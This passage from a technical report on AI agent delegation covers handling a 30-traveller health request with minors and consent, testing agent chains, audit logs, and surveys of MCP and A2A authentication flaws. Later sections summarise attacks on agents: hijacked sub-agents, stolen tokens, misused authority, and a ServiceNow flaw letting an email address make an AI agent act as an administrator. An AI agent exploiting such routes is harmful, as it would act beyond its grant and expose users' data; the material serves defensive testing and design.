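If a reliable issuer signs the statement "every member of party-88 is 18 or over", the health agent can infer that each member is an adult. To sign it truthfully, the issuer has to check all 30 people, and one child would make it false. The statement also has to refer to a fixed list of members, or it would cover a child who joins the party next week.

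### Applying the strictest rule to everyone

If the health agent can't tell which traveller is 12, it can treat everybody as 12. This needs little information and errs in favour of the child. Some of California's new rules allow companies to protect all users as minors. The approach works well when the other travellers lose almost nothing by it, as when the agent leaves sexual content out of travel advice.

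Applying it to every bundle would restrict many adults. In the calculation above, 77% of adults in parties of 30 would receive child settings because of someone else in the party. An adult with a sensitive question about sexual health might then get no useful answer.

ChatGPT's age prediction applies stricter settings to individual accounts. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, those settings include a sensitive-content filter that teenagers can't turn off. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system is also meant to treat adults as adults. A health agent that gave all 30 travellers the teen settings would defeat that purpose by restricting any adults among them.

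There may also be no single strictest rule to apply to everyone. COPPA can require a company to give a parent notice and control over a child's details, while an adult's consent may cover only the health company, not relatives. Sending every traveller's health notes to a family member would help meet the requirement for the child but violate the terms of the adult's consent. Medical advice can conflict too, since a dose of malaria tablets reduced for a 12-year-old may not protect a grown man.

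The agent can apply the strictest rule to everyone only if the rules can be ranked by strictness, as when one forbids all advertising and another forbids only some. If they can't be ranked, the agent has to handle the people separately or leave out the action those rules cover.

### Acting only within permissions everyone shares

The agent can also limit its actions to those that every member of the group permits, which suits a shared session. Under this rule, the chief financial officer's agent in South's example could use salary data in the shared channel only if everyone there had access to it.

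Requiring every person's permission prevents anyone from gaining access through somebody else's authority, but large groups have few permissions in common. If each of 30 people independently grants a permission with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them grant it is only about 4%. One refusal stops the action for everybody, including the other 29 people, whom the refusal may not concern.

The agent has to recalculate the permissions that everyone in the chat shares whenever someone joins. It must also start a fresh context or remove earlier material that the newcomer isn't allowed to see, because the model can repeat anything still in the conversation. Shared permissions don't account for age, so everyone may have permission to read an article that is unsuitable for a 12-year-old in the group.

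Sometimes it is easier to keep a vulnerable person out of the shared session. Tom's Guide's *You can control what your kids see in ChatGPT* explains that parents can turn off group chats on a teenager's account. This prevents one kind of exposure, but it also excludes the teenager from a school project run in one. A health company that keeps someone out of a shared session should therefore offer them a private conversation instead.

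### Pausing to ask

If an approval is missing, the health agent can pause and ask for it. This is the only response that lets someone who hasn't yet chosen make a real choice. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) requests wallet proofs during a task, but it is experimental and may change in ways that break existing software.

Pausing works badly for a bundled request because an A2A task has only one status. If the agent needs approval from traveller 17 and sets the status to TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED, the entire task waits, including the work for the other 29 travellers. The "auth-required" response from MuleSoft's gateway also applies to the whole task.

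Suppose each of 30 travellers independently has a 95% chance of answering within an hour. A single task that needs all 30 answers can continue within the hour only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). If each traveller has a separate task, an average of 28.5 tasks can continue within the hour.

The specification lets the health agent deliver finished results as separate artifacts and then pause the task until traveller 17 answers. This is only a partial remedy, because a calling agent that waits for the task to be completed may ignore the 29 finished results. If the health agent marks the task complete instead, the task can't accept traveller 17's late answer, and the calling agent has to start a new one. Giving each traveller a separate task from the start is simpler.

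Each question also needs a deadline and a fallback. If traveller 17 doesn't reply by the deadline, the agent should treat the silence as a refusal and send general advice.

### Relying on the caller's promise

The health company can have the travel company promise in a contract that every traveller is an adult or has a parent's permission, and that all have agreed to share their details. This requires no new protocol, and the travel company is better placed to check these facts. The contract can also require records and audits and make the travel company pay for false statements. If the health company is only a processor, the travel company is responsible for finding a legal ground.

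But in the party of 30, the promise would be false for at least the three who refused, and compensation between companies wouldn't make their details private again. A controller relying on consent must also be able to prove that each person consented, which a general promise doesn't do.

A contract is therefore most useful when it supports facts about individuals. The travel company can promise that it took each age from a flight booking and that it will report corrections within a day. The health company then has a reason to trust 30 separate ages, and it can check a sample of them.

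### Refusing

The health agent should reject the request when a mistake could cause serious harm and the caller can't supply the missing facts. In A2A, an agent can do this by setting the task's state to TASK_STATE_REJECTED, either at the start or later.

If the health agent rejects the whole task, the 27 people who agreed don't get the service they wanted, and the travel assistant may turn to a less careful agent. The health agent should reject only as much as it needs to and tell the caller what is missing. For an invalid request, the specification recommends naming the fields that failed and explaining why, so the reply could ask for one age and one consent record per item.

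Explaining why a traveller received only general advice can reveal a choice he may have wanted to keep private. For example, the organiser might read "No personal advice for traveller 9 because he refused consent". The reply should use the same neutral wording for everyone who receives general advice, whether they refused, didn't answer or are waiting for a parent's consent.

### A decision procedure for the party of 30

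The health agent's software can combine these responses in the following order. It should complete the first four steps before any model receives a traveller's details.

1. **Check whether the answer needs personal facts.** If the party asks only which documents Kenya requires at the border, answer once in language suitable for everyone and discard the health notes.
2. **Match each item to one person.** If that isn't possible, return the request with a list of what is missing. Offer general advice in the meantime.
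3. **Fill gaps cautiously.** Treat an unknown age as under 18 and a missing consent record as a refusal.
4. **Remove what the agent may not use.** This includes the health details of anyone who refused or who still needs a parent's permission.
5. **Choose the size of each call.** Use one call per person when health details matter, and one per policy profile when they don't.
6. **Pause individually.** Open a separate task for each missing approval and set a deadline.
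7. **Combine only what a joint result needs.** Use constraints such as available dates, and take only actions that everyone affected permits.
8. **Return each answer separately.** Send it to the traveller or, for a young child, to a parent.

The travel company's original message fails at step 2 because it contains health notes for 30 people but only totals for age, place and consent. The health company has already received three sets of notes that it shouldn't have, so its software should delete all the notes, send a general leaflet and ask for one item per traveller.

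Suppose the travel company replies with the rows grouped above. It has taken each age from flight bookings and signed it, and has sent health notes only for those who agreed. The two Californian minors are 12 and 16. The two German minors are a 15-year-old who agreed and a 17-year-old who refused. The health company accepts the ages under its contract and applies Germany's threshold of 16 for consent. It also asks for a parent's permission for the 12-year-old, whether or not COPPA requires it.

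| Traveller | What the health agent does |
|---|---|
| 24 adults who agreed | Gives each one personal advice in a separate call |
| 2 adults who refused | Gives general advice for adults |
| The 16-year-old, who agreed | Gives personal advice in a separate call, with settings for teenagers |
| The 17-year-old, who refused | Gives general advice for teenagers |
| The 15-year-old, who agreed | Gives general advice for teenagers now, and personal advice if a parent authorises it |
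| The 12-year-old, who agreed | Gives a parent general advice for children now, and personal advice if the parent gives permission |

The agent makes 25 personal calls straight away. The other five travellers need four versions of the general advice, because the two German teenagers can share one. Grouping therefore saves only one call. If nobody had asked a personal question, the agent could have ignored consent to health data and served all 30 travellers with five calls, one for each combination of age band and place in the party.

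If the party also wants a single clinic appointment, the agent can ask each traveller or parent for available dates and use ordinary software to find a common one. It can do this while the two minors are still waiting for a parent's permission, because scheduling doesn't require their health details.

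## Testing whether each person's protections survive the chain

The health agent may pass the travellers' questions to a clinic's agent, which then asks a pharmacy's agent what to supply. Whoever accepts or rejects this chain should run questions from invented travellers through all of it and judge it by what the last agent does. Checking that the first agent behaves well proves little, because a traveller's age or refusal can be lost at any later step.

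### Seeding the chain with test users

Each test user needs an ordinary booking, a set of facts and a correct result, which the tester writes down before the run. The user's question should require the last agent to use those facts. For example, "Which malaria tablets should I take, and can the pharmacy supply them?" works well because the answer depends on the user's age and health.

The tester also gives each user a marker, such as an allergy to a medicine with an invented name. If the marker turns up in another user's answer, or at a company the user never agreed to share it with, the chain has leaked it. Someone should read a sample of the answers as well as searching for the exact name, because a language model may write "a drug allergy" instead.

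The test should include some pairs of users who differ in only one fact. If the two users in a pair should get different results but get the same one, the chain either lost that fact or didn't use it, and the records at each step should show which.

The test also needs adults who agreed to everything and should get full personal advice. Without them, a chain that refuses everybody would pass.

The companies have to agree to the test beforehand, and the pharmacy's staff need a list of orders not to dispatch. The agents shouldn't see that list. Test users also shouldn't have names like "Test Minor 1", because the model would know from the name how it was expected to behave.

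### The six cases

| Test user | Correct result at the last agent | Likely wrong result | Where it shows in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 12-year-old alone | Child rules, and a parent's permission before personal advice | Adult advice | The age is in one agent's incoming request but not in its outgoing one |
| A 12-year-old among 29 adults | Child rules for the 12-year-old only | Adult rules for all 30, or child rules for all 30 | One decision covers the whole party |
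| Two 15-year-olds, one in Germany and one in Belgium | A parent's authorisation for the German user only, if the service relies on consent | The same treatment for both | Both decisions cite the same rule, or the request has no country |
| An adult who withdraws consent in mid-task | No use of the health notes once the agreed delay has passed | The clinic's agent finishes the job from its own copy | A use of the notes has a later time than the withdrawal plus the delay |
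| A traveller with no age | Child rules until someone supplies an age | Adult rules by default | The decision contains an age that no incoming request contained |
| A 12-year-old whom the caller declares an adult, along with everyone else | Child rules or a question about age, if other evidence contradicts the caller | Adult rules | The record treats the caller's declaration as a verified age |

A missing age is easy to mishandle in code. If a program stores "is a minor" as true or false and defaults to false, it treats every traveller without a recorded age as an adult. The tester should try an absent field, an empty one and an impossible value such as 212, since software may handle each differently.

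To test withdrawal, the user should withdraw consent after the health agent has sent the notes to the clinic's agent but before the pharmacy's agent has answered. With tokens capped at five minutes, the tester can check as soon as the agreed delay has passed and again an hour later. The second check may catch an agent that kept the notes in its conversation history.

The test must include some evidence that the declared age is false, such as a birth date in the clinic's own file or the phrase "my teacher says" in the question. If nothing available to the called agent contradicts the declaration, the agent cannot detect the lie. The tester can then check only that the agent recorded the age as a declaration and withheld anything its operator reserves for verified adults.

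### Records for rebuilding one person's path

When a test fails, the companies have to find the step that caused it. They will have the same task if a real parent complains. A record at the clinic's agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T11:32:08Z",
  "trace": "t-6c19",
  "item": 17,
  "step": "s-3",
  "previous_step": "s-2",
  "person": "p-90be",
  "caller": "health-agent",
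  "token_id": "b41e77d0",
  "age": { "value": 15, "source": "travel.example, flight booking" },
  "country": { "value": "DE", "source": "travel.example, home address" },
  "consent": { "record": "c-5534", "status": "awaiting parent" },
  "rule": "germany-under-16, version 12",
  "action": "general advice",
  "sent_to": ["pharmacy-agent"]
}
```

The trace number stays the same at every company, so an investigator can follow a request even though the person's pseudonym changes. The item number distinguishes traveller 17 from the other 29 in the same bundle. The two step numbers show the order of the calls even if the companies' clocks aren't synchronized. The rule's version lets an investigator judge the decision by the rules in force at the time, and the list of recipients shows who must be told if the person withdraws consent.

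Nested actor claims in a token can name the earlier agents, but they don't show what facts each agent received or what it did with them. A2A's records don't show this either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the protocol records the state of each task, so a task can be marked "completed" even if it gave a child an adult's dose.

The record leaves out the token itself and, like the consent record, the health details. Each company should also link its log entries in a hash chain, so that later changes are detectable.

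Compare a log that names only a service account, which is an account for software and not for a person:

```text
11:32:08  health-svc  read_record  OK
11:32:08  health-svc  read_record  OK
11:32:09  health-svc  read_record  OK
```

These lines don't show whose records the agent read, or whether any belonged to a traveller who had refused. An investigator could try to match the times with the travel company's log, which might work if there was only one request, but not if 30 travellers' questions arrived within two seconds.

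Many tool servers naturally produce this kind of log. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, explain that the systems behind an MCP server typically receive only the server's identity. They found servers that signed in once to a service such as Slack with a powerful credential and then used it for every caller, so Slack could not distinguish misuse from normal work. Software accounts are also very common. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis in which non-human identities in companies outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1.

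A good final check is to give the logs to someone who didn't run the test and ask them to reconstruct what happened to traveller 17. If they need to ask the developers, the logs are incomplete.

### How many clean runs are enough

If each request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate, 300 requests would produce no failures only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A tester who sees no failures in 300 requests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any run without failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests.

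| Independent requests, all correct | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 1% limit applies to the test's mix of cases as a whole. If the tester divides 300 requests equally among the six cases, each case gets only 50, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate for that case is no more than about 5.8%. A chain that mishandles 5% of withdrawals and nothing else would still pass all 300 requests about 8% of the time. To get the 1% limit for every case, the tester needs 300 requests per case, or 1,800 in all.

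It is easier to run many tests than to make them independent. Ten bundles of 30 travellers contain 300 people, but if one missing field affects everyone in a bundle, the test is closer to ten requests than to 300, and the limit is 26%. Sending an identical request 300 times has a similar weakness, because ordinary code will handle it the same way each time. The tester should vary the wording, the ages, the countries, the time of day and the order of the travellers.

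One failure in 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Rerunning the test and keeping only the clean result is misleading, because a chain with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten. After a failure, the operator should find the cause, fix it and restart the count from zero. If the cause is a missing check, such as an agent that never forwards ages, the tester should reject the chain regardless of the percentage.

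Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A health agent that answers 10,000 questions from minors a year could mishandle 100 of them at that rate. The result covers only the versions the tester used, so a new model, a changed prompt or a different pharmacy agent requires a new test.

### How deployed servers check their callers

None of the surveys described here ran the six cases on a live chain, but researchers have studied the more basic question of whether servers check who is calling.

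*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two cybersecurity search engines to find MCP servers on the public internet, and confirmed that 7,973 were live by contacting them. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Of the three, only OAuth has a standard way for individual users to sign in and consent, so about 70% of the servers lacked one.

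Most of the open servers the researchers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone who could connect query a company's customer database, with more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses. The search engines also don't find servers on private networks, where a health company might well keep its servers.

Using OAuth didn't guarantee safety. The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers and confirmed at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. On 114 of them, anyone could anonymously register software with any return address, so an attacker who persuaded Anna to click a link could receive the approval code meant for her assistant. On 72, the consent page didn't show where the approval would go, so a log could truthfully record that Anna approved access even though she couldn't see who would get it. The researchers tested only servers that allowed automatic registration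 and that they could test from start to finish, so the results don't show that all 2,428 OAuth servers have flaws.

Huang and colleagues looked for a different fault in the source code of 6,137 MCP server projects. Once one user has authorised a server, the server may treat every later caller as authorised too. They report that 2,846 projects, or 46.4%, had missing, stored or reused authorisation of this kind. Their breakdown by category adds up to 3,160 insecure cases out of 5,714, or 55%, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about half". A tester can check for the fault by signing in as Anna, then calling the same server as a second user who hasn't signed in and confirming that the second call fails.

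Much less is known about A2A. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found just 310 valid Agent Cards. They checked the cards' descriptions for deception and judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. They didn't measure how the agents authenticated callers, and A2A leaves authentication optional. Their search may also have missed agents that companies share only with partners.

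### Attacks on agent frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker completely controls what an agent's model writes, and ask whether the software around the model can still limit the damage. They consider four attacks:

- tricking an agent into misusing authority that it legitimately has
- stealing a token and using it elsewhere
- getting an agent to use permissions that its task doesn't need
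- taking over a sub-agent that has too much access

They derive eight requirements from these, including authority that traces back to a human's grant, permissions that can only narrow at each step, and complete audit records.

They first built a simple system in which all agents share one powerful credential and the model decides what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded, as expected from that design. They then examined four widely used products in their default state. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements, though none is presented as an authorization system. MCP fully met one requirement, short-lived credentials, and partly met five. It did not narrow permissions from agent to agent or provide audit records.

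Their own solution is a broker of about 160 lines of code that runs outside the model and checks every tool call. It blocked all four attacks and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held the shared credential.

These results support checking permissions outside the model, but they don't show how often deployed systems fail, because the study tested no deployed system or live model. Developers can also add the missing checks to the frameworks. The ratings involve judgement, and a second table in the paper rates MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and audit. The forged tokens were random or altered, and a stolen token worked when the researchers let an attacker present the victim's own software identity. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product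 built on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker for others to test.

For the travellers, the bigger limitation is that the eight requirements don't cover age, location or consent to data processing.

### ServiceNow: an email address accepted as proof

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for IT support and other internal work. In January 2026 it disclosed a flaw that could let an unauthenticated user impersonate another user and do whatever that person was entitled to do, according to its advisory as quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

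AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, describes two mistakes. Outside software could reach ServiceNow's AI agents through a chat interface that relied on the same secret for every customer. The interface also accepted an email address in the request as sufficient evidence of who the user was. An attacker who had the secret could give an administrator's email address and have an AI agent act with that administrator's rights. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

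The server did not require proof that the named person had signed in or had allowed the caller to act for them. Carrying the person's identity in the request would not have helped, because the request already did that and the server accepted it. A signed delegation token would have helped if the server had verified it and matched it to the caller.

A tester can add this as a seventh case by signing in as one test user and putting another's email address in the request. The agent should refuse or answer only as the first user. The tester should repeat the test on every interface that leads to the agent. ServiceNow's separate A2A interface required authentication, but the chat interface reached the same agents without it.

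The damage also depended on what the agents could do. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a public record of the flaw, classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges. AppOmni's demonstration used an example agent, installed for every customer, that could create records almost anywhere in the system. ServiceNow later removed that agent.

### Asana: other companies' data in the answers

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users at another. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana attributed the problem to its own code, not to an attack. The data could include tasks, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025).

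Asana didn't explain the coding error in its incident report, as Lyons pointed out in The Register, so the missing check is partly inferred. The server evidently didn't check that everything it returned belonged to the organisation of the user who asked.

Asana probably knew which user was making each request, since it offered customers logs for their own MCP users. More information about those users would have prevented the exposure only if the server had compared the user's identity with the owner of each record before answering. The identities were still useful afterwards, because a customer could ask which of its users' data might have been exposed.

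To catch a bug like this, a tester can create two organisations, put a project with an invented name in each, and request all available projects as a member of one organisation. The other organisation's project should never appear. With only one test organisation, the test would pass even if the bug were present.
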